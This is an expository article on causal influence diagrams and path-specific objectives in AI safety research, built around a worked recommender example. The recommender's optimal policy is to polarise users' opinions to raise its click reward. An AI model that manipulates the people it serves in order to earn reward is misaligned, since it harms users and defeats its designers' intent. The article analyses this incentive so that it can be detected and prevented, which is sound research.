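# Causal influence diagrams and an agent's path-specific effects on other agents

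## What a causal influence diagram represents

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It has a node for each choice an agent makes, each quantity that counts as the agent's reward, and each other relevant variable, with arrows for the causal links between them. AI safety researchers use these graphs to work out what a system trained on a given objective would have an incentive to do, before training it and without inspecting its code.

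The agent can be a person or a firm, but in this literature it is usually a machine-learning system, and the recurring worry is how the system earns its reward. Content recommendation is the standard example. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that a recommender can do well by making its users' preferences more predictable, when its designers wanted it to cater to the preferences users already had. This unintended manipulation increases the recommender's reward because users' preferences lie on a causal path from recommendations to clicks, and a CID shows that path.

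### Nodes, arrows and information links

The following invented example is small enough to solve by hand. A recommender makes a choice, D, between showing a user a neutral post and a polarising one. The post affects both the user's opinion, O, which ends up either moderate or polarised, and whether the user clicks, C. The opinion also affects the click. The recommender's utility, U, is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, minus a small fee (a licensing cost, say) whenever the post is neutral. The diagram therefore has five arrows: D → O, D → C, O → C, C → U and D → U. The example closely resembles one in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), where the posts are political or apolitical and the clicks themselves are the utility.

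D is a decision node, so the agent sets its value. U is a utility node, a real number that the agent tries to maximise. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum. O and C are chance nodes, whose values depend on the variables that point into them and on randomness. By convention, decisions are rectangles, utilities are diamonds or octagons, and chance nodes are circles or rounded boxes. Clicking is also a choice, and a multi-agent diagram would give the user their own decision and utility nodes. For now, the user is part of the environment, with fixed click rates.

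The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, so C has parents D and O. A directed path follows the arrows forwards. Three directed paths run from D to U. D → U carries the effect of the fee, D → C → U carries the effect of the post's own appeal, and D → O → C → U carries the effect of a changed opinion. The graph must be acyclic, meaning no directed path returns to its starting point. A repeated process, such as a month of recommendations, therefore needs a separate copy of each variable for every time step.

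Each arrow represents a claim about what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a garden sprinkler in an introductory post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. Turning the sprinkler on today changes how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow doesn't affect the sprinkler today, so the arrow runs from sprinkler to grass. A modeller who leaves out an arrow is also making a claim, often a stronger one, that there is no direct influence at all.

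Arrows into a decision node are also information links, which show what the agent knows when it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a person's fitness. The right intake depends on the person's physical activity, but the system observes only the step count from a fitness tracker. So the diagram has an arrow from physical activity to step count and an information link from step count to the decision, but no link from physical activity to the decision. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls the decision's parents observable and all other variables latent. An agent may still make a good guess at a latent variable. For example, the paper's weather-reporting system never observes sunshine, but it receives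 measurements that sunshine affects. The recommender in the illustration observes nothing before it acts, so D has no parents.

### From decision analysis to causal models

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which helps people make hard choices under uncertainty. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Ronald Howard and James Matheson date the diagrams' invention to the mid-1970s and recall that a single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. Their original paper, *Influence Diagrams*, presents the diagram as a formal description that a computer can process and people with no technical training can read. It circulated for decades as a 1981 technical report before the journal *Decision Analysis* first published it archivally in 2005 (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*).

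Early influence diagrams had only a mild influence on research into automated reasoning. Pearl's 2005 note *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives* attributes this to their lack of a formal basis for tasks such as determining from the graph which variables are independent and computing probabilities efficiently. Bayesian networks, graphs in which each variable has a probability distribution given its parents, had that basis from the start and became the focus of the field.

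Arrows in Bayesian networks and influence diagrams did not originally have to be causal. A Bayesian network can have an arrow from symptom to disease, as long as it represents the probabilities correctly. Judea Pearl's work on causality added the interventional reading, in which an arrow represents the effect of an outside change. Work on influence diagrams often required only the arrows downstream of the decision to be causal. In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid combined influence diagrams with explicit functions relating the variables, and called the result a functional influence diagram.

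The present framework begins with a 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, which required every arrow to be causal. Decision analysts had used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions, but this paper used them to predict what a trained system would be inclined to do. Its version attached probabilities to the nodes. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) identified a flaw in its definitions, which included incentives over things the agent could not bring about. Under those definitions, a chess program always had an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation. Limiting incentives to what an agent can influence requires tracing the effect of its decision through a particular variable. Probabilities given parents are poorly suited to this, so the 2020 paper used functions instead. The 2021 paper merged the two lines of work.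 Games between several agents have a parallel history, which *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) traces from influence diagrams to Koller and Milch's multi-agent version of 2003.

### From the graph to a model with numbers

A graph alone does not specify how strongly one variable affects another, but Pearl's structural causal model (SCM) does. It divides the variables into exogenous ones, which represent background factors the modeller does not explain, and endogenous ones, which are the nodes of interest. Each endogenous variable V has its own exogenous variable, E^V, and a function f^V that computes the value of V from E^V and the values of V's parents. The exogenous variables are independent of one another and have a probability distribution P. They are the only source of randomness in the model, so their values determine all the others. *The Design and Composition of Structural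 Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes this in terms of the graph, saying that all the randomness is in the root nodes, which are the nodes without parents.

A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adapts the SCM to a CID. Formally, it is a tuple ⟨G, E, F, P⟩, where G is the CID, E is the set of exogenous variables, F is a set of functions, one for every variable except the decision, and P is the distribution. The agent supplies the missing function, called a policy, which maps what it observes to what it does. The policy may also use the decision's own exogenous variable, which lets the agent randomise. Adding a policy to a SCIM gives an ordinary SCM, in which every probability and expected value is definite. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility.

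These are the numbers for the recommender:

| Post (D) | Chance of a polarised opinion | Click probability, moderate user | Click probability, polarised user | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Polarising | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

Turning the table into a SCIM requires functions that reproduce it. For the opinion, let E^O sort users into three types: 10% become polarised whichever post they see, 70% only if they see the polarising one, and 20% never. For the click, let E^C be a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and let the user click when E^C is at most ten times the click probability in the table. For example, a moderate user who sees a neutral post clicks when E^C is 5 or less.

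Other functions would reproduce the same table. For example, a few users might become polarised after a neutral post and stay moderate after a polarising one. No amount of data on which posts led to which opinions would show which functions are correct, because nobody observes the same user under both posts at once. Hammond and colleagues call this the main drawback of structural models, which require deterministic relationships that are often hard to determine in practice. The choice of functions doesn't affect the averages calculated below, because the random factors behind the click are independent of those behind the opinion.

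Papers differ slightly in what they call a "CID". Friedl and colleagues include the conditional probabilities, while Everitt, Carey and colleagues use the name only for the graph. The narrower usage is useful because it distinguishes between conclusions that follow from the arrows alone and those that need numbers.

### Setting a variable, and letting an effect through one variable only

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to x from outside the model by replacing the function for X with the constant x. Every other function stays the same. X no longer depends on its parents, and its descendants are computed using the new value. Y_x is the value Y takes under do(X = x).

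Setting a variable differs from observing it. Suppose the recommender tosses a fair coin to pick the post. Among users who turn out polarised, about 84% click, largely because eight in nine of them saw the polarising post. If somebody instead polarised every user directly, do(O = polarised), while the coin toss continued, half the users would see each post and the click rate would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. A recommender that knew of the intervention in advance would drop the coin and always show the polarising post, so the effect of an intervention depends on whether the agent can adapt its policy to it, a distinction that Hammond and colleagues also draw.

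The meaning of do(O = polarised) is open to question, because no one can set opinions directly. According to a reply in the discussion beneath their post, the causal structure is objective only if there is a well-defined way to measure each variable and a well-defined way to set it. This standard is easy to meet for sprinklers but harder for opinions, so there is reason to define opinions carefully in a diagram.

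Because all the randomness in a SCIM comes from the exogenous variables, it also supports counterfactuals, which compare what happens to the same user under different actions while those variables keep the same values. For example, suppose a user of the middle kind, whom only the polarising post would polarise, has a click draw of 5. After a neutral post, this user stays moderate and clicks, and the recommender's utility is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If the post had been polarising, the user would have become polarised and clicked, and the utility would have been 1.

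A nested counterfactual mixes these two worlds. In this example, the user sees the neutral post but holds the opinion that the polarising post would have produced. The click probability is now 0.4, so the user, whose draw is 5, does not click. The recommender still pays the fee, so its utility is −0.05. This quantity is written U_{O_d}, where O_d is the opinion under action d. It is the utility computed with the opinion set to O_d and the action left as it really was. If d is the polarising post and the recommender actually shows the neutral one, the average over all users is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.37. The neutral post with its natural effect on opinion gives 0.44, so a polarised audience lowers the utility of a recommender that keeps showing neutral posts by 0.07. Instrumental control incentives, which formalise the idea of an agent having a use for influencing a variable, are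 based on comparisons of this kind.

A plain intervention on the opinion cannot achieve the same result. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) explains why with the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which alters how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still be effective if it caused no headaches. Modelling a world with no headaches at all gives the wrong answer, because people also get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for those. The manufacturer's question requires switching off only the path from drug to headache, and Pearl observes that the do-notation alone cannot express this. In a second example, which involves another agent, a firm wants to know what a decision would be worth if it could conceal the decision from a competitor. This question is also about the decision's effect with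 one path switched off, in this case the path through the competitor's reaction.

The same is true of the recommender. Under do(O = moderate), every user is moderate, including the one in ten who would have become polarised after a neutral post, so the intervention describes a different population of users. A designer who wants the recommender to leave opinions alone is thinking of the actual population as it would be without the polarising post's influence.

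### What an ordinary optimiser does

With nothing to observe, the recommender's policy is just a choice of post. For each post, expected utility is the average of the two click probabilities, weighted by how likely each opinion is after that post, less the fee:

Neutral: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.44

Polarising: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78

Randomising does not help. A recommender that shows the polarising post with probability p has expected utility 0.44 + 0.34p, which is largest at p = 1, so the only optimal policy is to show that post every time.

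The fee accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.34 gap. Most users start out moderate, and a moderate user clicks on the polarising post with probability 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the neutral post. The polarising post still scores higher because it usually polarises the user, and a polarised user clicks on such posts with probability 0.9. Of its expected 0.78 clicks, 0.72 come from polarised users.

The utility function has no term for opinion that the designers could delete. Farquhar and colleagues point out that leaving a variable out of the reward is not enough when it interacts with other variables that the reward does depend on. Adding a term for opinion is not much better, because someone would have to specify which opinions users ought to hold, and the recommender would have an incentive to steer users towards them. The designers also can't forbid the recommender to affect clicks, because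 they built it to do that. They object to only one of the ways in which a post can lead to a click. They therefore need to specify, precisely enough for a machine to optimise, that the agent may get clicks but not by changing the user.

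## Drawing the graph and deciding which nodes are agents

An instruction to win clicks without changing the user is usable only if the diagram shows changing the user as a separate path, which depends on the person drawing it. Drawing the diagram involves six steps: choosing whose incentives to analyze, listing the variables, drawing the causal arrows, drawing the information links, placing the utility nodes, and marking which remaining nodes are other agents' decisions.

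### From a system to a diagram

"The recommender" could mean the trained network that picks posts, the training process that produced the network, or the company that runs both. The choice matters because only some of these would behave differently if their actions began to have different effects. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, most reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from rewards by trial and error, have a fixed policy after training, but retraining them in a changed environment would produce a different policy. So when we ask what an objective encourages, the agent is the training process, and D is the post that a fully trained recommender shows.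 Analysing the company would need another diagram, with profit as the utility.

The variables should include whatever the agent might use as a means and whatever anyone involved values. Besides being measurable and settable, each variable needs values that cover every possibility without overlapping, as Kenton and colleagues advise. In the running example, "moderate or polarised" doesn't cover a user with no opinion, so the modeller must add a third value or count such users as moderate. Variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. "Clicks" and "clicks on polarising posts" fail this condition, because a user with no clicks can't have clicked on a polarising post. A sensible rule for how finely to divide variables is to use separate nodes for any two effects the designers would treat differently.

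An arrow runs from W to V if changing W alters the distribution of V while every other variable stays fixed. With the polarising post held fixed, changing the user's opinion from moderate to polarised raises the click probability from 0.3 to 0.9, so the diagram needs the arrow O → C. Few modellers can run that experiment on opinions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three other starting points: a standard template, prior knowledge, and an algorithm that learns the structure from data. Templates are quick to use, but the usual one for reinforcement learning has a single "state" node at each time step, which includes any people instead of giving them their own nodes. Algorithms often can't identify a single graph. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) explains that their output may represent a class of graphs that fit the data equally well.

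Language models can now propose the arrows too. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws a CID of its own task, acts on it, and revises it based on what happens. A human reviewer can then check the diagram. But *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* argues that causal evidence has to come from data, explicit assumptions, formal methods and expert judgement, and that an arrow proposed by an AI agent is not such evidence. A modeller who is unsure about an arrow should usually keep it, because leaving out a real arrow removes a path from the analysis, whereas the effect along an unnecessary path may later turn out to be zero.

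Information links should show only what the agent observes when it makes a decision, not what it learned in training. Langlois and Everitt modelled a system whose actions a human could override, and drew an information link from the override to a node for the agent's policy. A reader could take this to mean that the agent sees each override before it acts, but it only adapts during training to the fact that overrides happen. Kenton and colleagues later redrew the diagram without the link.

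For a trained system, the utility nodes represent what the training rewards, even if its designers hoped to reward something else. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) proposes one utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, with arrows from that variable and from its causal children. The recommender would get one node for clicks and another for the fee, but none for opinion, which matters only as a means. Applied mechanically, the rule would also draw an arrow from opinion to the fee node, because opinion is a causal child of the post. The fee doesn't depend on opinion, so the modeller should drop that arrow to avoid creating a path that carries no effect.

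Utility nodes do not fit well with the advice on logical independence, because their parents determine their values by definition. If one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer, their utilities are logically opposed, but neither causes the other. For this reason, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats utilities as functions of the variables and leaves them out of the graph. Utility nodes are still convenient for tracing paths, because a path needs an endpoint.

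### When a person is a decision node

A person drawn as a chance node, as the user has been so far, reacts to each post with fixed click probabilities. A decision node lets those probabilities change if clicking has different consequences for the user. For example, if polarising headlines began to lead to empty pages, most users would learn to ignore them. Fixed probabilities may be accurate enough for an afternoon's test, but they are a poor model of how users behave when a recommender runs for a year.

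Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe a simplification in which every decision but one follows a fixed policy. It is valid when no other policy or mechanism adapts to the change under study. It fails, for example, when an adversary becomes more cautious after learning that the agent has better information. The extra information can then lower the agent's expected utility, which could not happen if the adversary's behaviour stayed the same.

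Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to single-agent diagrams using the example of two mice heading for the same cheese. If one mouse assumes that its moves can't influence the other mouse, it leaves out a crucial part of the problem. Diagrams with several agents can include that influence, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

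That work lies in predicting what every agent will do, which the later section on equilibrium covers. Labelling the nodes takes almost no work. A modeller can label the click as the user's decision and still use fixed click rates in the calculations. The label is still useful in that case because it determines which paths count as agent-influencing. LCDT also requires it, because an LCDT agent plans as if it could not affect any other decision.

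A node that combines people with objects can't be labelled correctly. Suppose the platform rewards the recommender for "views", and a view is either a click or a video that starts playing automatically. On the path from post to views to utility, the views node is partly a human choice and partly a software setting. Marking it as a decision counts the effect of autoplay as influence on a person, while leaving it as a chance node treats influence on people as a technical effect. Splitting it into two nodes, a click and an automatic play, each with its own arrow into the utility, solves the problem. The "state" node in a standard template often has to be split in the same way.

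### Testing for agency by changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. To test for agents, they give every ordinary variable V a mechanism variable Ṽ, which specifies how V depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy.

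In the example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is otherwise the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 for reaching it. Here X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, Ũ is the distribution of the cheese's location and D̃ is the mouse's policy. If the mouse chooses right, it reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

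The procedure has three stages:

1. Find the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, mechanisms included, hold all the others fixed, vary the first and see whether the second responds. With six variables there are 30 pairs. If the cheese moves so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the mouse switches to going left, which gives an arrow Ũ → D̃. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up opposite its choice, it also switches, which gives X̃ → D̃.
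2. Find out which of the arrows between mechanisms reflect something the agent values for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues call these arrows terminal. An arrow W̃ → Ṽ is terminal if Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W has no effect on its children, but stops responding when V has no effect on its own children. Ũ → D̃ passes both parts. U has no children to begin with, and a mouse whose choice no longer affected its position would have no reason to care where the cheese was. X̃ → D̃ fails, because the ice stops mattering once the mouse's position has no bearing on whether it gets the cheese.
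3. Label the nodes. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision. A variable whose mechanism sends one is a utility. The rest are chance nodes, and decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. So D is the mouse's decision, U is its utility and X is a chance node.

The agent must be able to learn about each change to a mechanism, so the experimenter repeats the trial many times with the change in place and records the policy the mouse settles on. A change made in only one trial, after the mouse has finished learning, is an ordinary intervention, and the mouse's policy can't adapt to it.

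The same test can establish whether the user's click, C, is a decision, but only if another variable is added to the graph. So far, the only child of C is the recommender's utility, and users don't adjust their clicking when the recommender's reward changes, so the procedure would label C a chance node. The missing variable is something the user gets from clicking, such as whether the article is worth reading. If users click less after a month of worthless articles, and would stop adjusting if clicks no longer opened anything, then the click is a decision and the article's worth is the user's utility. The new variable is not on any path to the recommender's reward, so adding it changes only the label on C.

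### Assumptions and criticism

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Each agent has decisions that lead to its own utility, and no two agents share a utility. Agents respond optimally to every change. They break ties between equally good policies consistently. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows. Finally, the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way, which is feasible in a software simulation but not with human opinions. Without these assumptions, the procedure can still detect many decisions, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

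The procedure fails when agents share a utility, and this failure affects how paths are sorted. In an assistance game, a robot and a human pursue the same utility, but only the human knows what it is. The procedure attributes all their decisions to one agent, so any path from the robot's action through the human's choices would seem to pass only through the robot's own later decisions. The list of agent-influencing paths would then be empty.

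MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. The mouse's world can be modelled with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. They also object that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer. Their alternative measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69. This measure also depends heavily on the choice of variables, since any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes.

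Separating mechanisms from ordinary variables also assumes that policies change slowly. This is reasonable for a mouse learning over hundreds of trials, but a person who reads one news story about a manipulative recommender may change how they click that same day.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness is not an objective property. Kenton and colleagues accept part of this. In their example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. The blueprint is the decision if the model includes all three variables, but the thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves the blueprint out. In the comments on Kenton's forum summary, co-author Tom Everitt replied to a question about computing requirements that the main value of such work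 is conceptual clarification, and that practical algorithms are "almost irrelevant" to it.

This is a smaller problem for sorting paths than it sounds. Adults plainly adapt to the consequences of their choices, so a modeller can mark a user's click as a decision without running an experiment. The label is less certain for software components, institutions and groups, where it can depend on how the modeller divides up the system.

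### How one arrow or label changes the list of paths

The table shows which of the recommender's three paths to its utility pass through another agent's decision under four versions of the diagram.

| Version of the diagram | Agent-influencing paths | Other paths |
|---|---|---|
| The click is the user's decision | D → C → U and D → O → C → U | D → U |
| The click is a chance node | None | All three |
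| The click is the user's decision, but the arrow O → C is missing | D → C → U | D → U |
| The opinion is a decision and the click is a chance node | D → O → C → U | D → C → U and D → U |

Only the last version picks out exactly the path the designers object to, but its labels are the hardest to defend, because people don't usually choose their opinions for their consequences, whereas clicking is clearly a choice. Whether a path passes through another agent's decision is a separate question from whether it changes something about the user that we want left alone, and a modeller should not relabel a node to make the two criteria agree.

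The missing arrow in the third version would be hard to spot because platforms record posts and clicks but rarely opinions. In the running example, 49% of users would click on the neutral post and 78% on the polarising one. A model in which opinion has no effect on clicks can reproduce both figures exactly. It also gives the same expected utilities, 0.44 and 0.78, and so the same optimal policy. To detect the arrow, someone has to measure opinions or change how posts affect opinions.

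Mislabelling has already caused trouble in a real design, the actor-critic system. The critic learns to predict how much reward each action will earn, and the actor learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. In 2019 Paul Christiano pointed out privately that one could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent and the actor as a chance node. No path in that diagram runs from the critic's prediction through the state of the world or the actual reward to the critic's utility, so the diagram shows no incentive to influence either. Yet the system as a whole clearly does try to influence both. Kenton and colleagues show that their procedure labels the actor and critic as two separate agents. A coarser diagram, with the whole system as one agent that maximises reward, is also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing justification for merging the two, which is that several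 agents may be drawn as one when the simpler model is a faithful abstraction of the detailed one.

### The world's graph, the agent's graph and the training objective

A trained system involves three causal structures, which may differ. The first is the structure of the real world, where posts change opinions and opinions change clicks. The second is the causal model the agent uses to plan, which may leave out parts of the real structure. The third is the structure of the training objective, meaning the variables that the computed reward depends on.

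A recommender could plan with a model that contains only the post and the click. It would learn the click rates of 49% and 78%, show the polarising post every time, and polarise most of its users without representing their opinions. An agent can therefore change opinions even if its own model has no path to them. People also act on incomplete models. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews, among other work, research by Schumacher and Thysen on contracts for agents who evaluate their actions with the wrong causal model.

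The training objective can also hide an arrow. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. In their diagram, no path runs from the post through the changed opinion to the reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers train the user model on past clicks, it reflects how earlier users responded after recommendations had changed their opinions. A difference in how opinions respond to posts would then change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. This influence runs between mechanisms, so the ordinary diagram doesn't show it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a way of building the user model that avoids this problem, but both versions have the same diagram. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentives read from a graph are reliable only if no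 mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism.

### Inferring an agent's causal model from its behaviour

If the agent's own model matters, it would help to recover it from the agent's behavior. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all CIDs that meet the theorem's assumptions, an observer can recover the causal graph and the joint distribution over all variables upstream of the utility. The observer must know the agent's utility and see its optimal policy under every mixture of local changes to the environment. The proof works by finding the points at which the best action switches.

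The running example has a switch of this kind. Let r be the probability that the polarising post leaves a user polarised, which is normally 0.8. The polarising post's expected utility is 0.3 + 0.6r, while the neutral post's stays at 0.44, so the best choice switches when r is about 0.23. If experimenters lower r and the recommender switches at that point, it is behaving as if opinion affects clicks. A recommender that plans with only posts and clicks would keep choosing the polarising post until its click data changed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) restates the theorem for imperfect agents. If the agent's loss relative to the best policy is always at most δ, the recovered model's error is bounded by a function of δ that is zero when δ is zero.

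*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals, and gives algorithms for extracting the model from the policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) considers agents that see only part of a random environment. The 2025 paper compares its algorithms, which infer a world model from a policy and a goal, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a world model. An observer who has only the policy can't infer both the goal and the world model, since any behaviour is optimal for an agent that values every outcome equally, as Jørgensen and colleagues note.

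Observers of deployed systems usually see behaviour in only one or a few environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what can be inferred from that behaviour. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility in its internal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. In training, the first treatment succeeds 40% of the time and the second 60%. The system then moves to patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper constructs two internal models that agree on everything observed in training but differ for these new patients. Under one, the treatments succeed 20% and 80% of the time, so the system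 should choose the second. Under the other, they succeed 80% and 40% of the time, so it should choose the first. Observers can't tell which model the system has, however much training data they collect.

The data often still narrow the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out some action in the new environment, and watching the agent in several environments tightens the bounds. In the medical example, the perceived advantage of the second treatment must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't exclude either choice. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, no behaviour in training lets the observer rule out any action.

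Training can also leave an agent with a goal that only resembles the intended one. Suppose the medical system pursues its own measure of health, which is positive in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure is positive. The lower bound on the second treatment's perceived advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the relation between the two measures is unknown, the bound falls to −1 and the observed behaviour gives no information.

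These limits would hold even with unlimited data, and there are others in practice. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models that had the correct causal graph with models that had none. The graph made no difference to their errors in altered environments when the models could observe everything, but it stopped errors from spreading when they could observe only part of the scene. However, learning a robust causal model from raw, correlated sensor readings with few interventions proved "practically intractable". A modeller who wants to know which paths run through people will therefore still have to draw most of the graph by hand.

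## Sorting the paths and reading off the agent's incentives

### Listing the paths

With a finished diagram, listing the paths is mechanical. Start at the decision and follow every outgoing arrow, branching wherever a node has more than one. Keep each route that reaches a utility node and discard those that stop elsewhere. The search always ends because the graph has no cycles. A path is agent-influencing if it passes through a decision that belongs to another agent. If the click is the user's decision, the recommender has one path that avoids the user and two that don't:

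| Path | What it carries | Passes through the user's decision | Changes the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D → U | The fee | No | No |
| D → C → U | The post's own appeal | Yes | No |
| D → O → C → U | The effect of a changed opinion | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns differ only for the post's own appeal. A rule against influencing the user at all excludes both paths through the click and leaves only the fee. The polarising post is free, so a recommender that followed this rule would always show it and polarise 80% of its users, as before. A rule against influencing the user's opinion excludes only the last path, so the recommender could still compete for clicks with posts that appeal to users as they are, which is what its designers wanted.

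The number of paths grows quickly. Suppose the recommender picks a post on Monday and another on Tuesday, opinions carry over from one day to the next, and the recommender sees Monday's click before it chooses Tuesday's post. Ten paths now run from Monday's post to a reward, and all but the one to Monday's fee pass through the user. Six of the ten also pass through the recommender's own decision on Tuesday. They are agent-influencing because they reach that decision through the user's click on Monday, not because they pass through the decision itself.

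In a large diagram, we can use two shortcuts instead of listing every path. A variable X lies on some path from D to U if the arrows lead from D to X and from X to U. Some path avoids the other agents if D still leads to a utility after we delete their decision nodes.

### Four incentive concepts

The list shows how a post can affect the reward, but not whether the recommender has a use for any variable on those paths. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, defines four concepts for answering this, each with a test that needs only the graph. Two concern what the agent knows or reacts to, and the other two concern what it could change.

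The running example needs one more variable to illustrate all four. The new node, T, is the user's type from the first section (10% always polarised, 70% only by the polarising post, 20% never), and it has an arrow into opinion. For now, the recommender cannot observe T.

A variable has positive value of information if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. A recommender that observed each user's type would still show the polarising post to the first two groups. It would switch to the neutral post for the 20% who never become polarised, because they click on the polarising post only 30% of the time. Expected utility would rise from 0.78 to 0.81, so the type has a value of information of 0.03. Value of information applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, because the agent can't observe the effects of a decision before making it.

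The graphical test begins by adding an information link from X to D. The graph admits value of information for X if X could then reveal something about a utility downstream of D, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. D-separation is the formal rule for checking this. It applies to every connection between X and the utility, regardless of the direction of the arrows. A known variable along a connection blocks it, unless two arrows meet at that variable. Where two arrows meet, the connection is open only if the agent knows that variable or one of its descendants. If every connection is blocked, the observation is nonrequisite, and an agent can ignore it without losing anything.

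A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some change to the variable would change the decision. If the recommender can observe the user's type, the type has a response incentive, because the best post depends on it. An agent can also respond to a variable that it never observes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. Every optimal predictor may therefore respond to race through the school, although it would gain nothing from also being told the student's race. If the predictor couldn't see which school a student attended, it could no longer respond to race, but knowing the student's race would become valuable.

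Removing the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the graph's minimal reduction. The graph admits a response incentive on X if the minimal reduction still has a directed path from X to the decision D. Designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button, but a response incentive on race is bad because it means that every optimal predictor would treat some students differently if their race were different.

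A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could earn more by deciding how X behaves. A recommender that could set opinions directly would polarise everyone, show the polarising post and earn 0.90, a gain of 0.12. It would gain the same amount by turning every user into the type that the post polarises. The graphical test looks for a directed path from X to a utility in the minimal reduction.

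The recommender has no means of changing a user's type, and value of control takes no account of that. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) requires both that the variable is useful to the agent and that the agent's decision can influence it. The table compares the four concepts when the recommender observes nothing:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | ICI |
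|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's type | 0.03 | No | 0.12 | No |
| Opinion | Not applicable | No | 0.12 | Yes |
| Click | Not applicable | No | 0.22 | Yes |

### The instrumental control incentive

Formally, a model with a single decision has an ICI on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa^D]

for some alternative action d and some decision context pa^D, which is a set of values for whatever the agent observes. The right-hand side is the ordinary expected utility. On the left, the agent acts as it normally would, but X alone behaves as if the agent had chosen d. This is the nested counterfactual from the first section, averaged over users. The difference between the two sides is what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, in this case the effect of the decision on utility by way of X.

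In the running example, the only optimal policy is to show the polarising post, which earns 0.78. Now keep that post but let opinions form as they would after the neutral one, so that 90% of users are moderate and 10% are polarised. Expected utility becomes

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36

The recommender loses 0.42, more than half of what it earns, so there is an ICI on opinion. There is also an ICI on the click, because the recommender would earn 0.49 if users clicked as often as they do after the neutral post.

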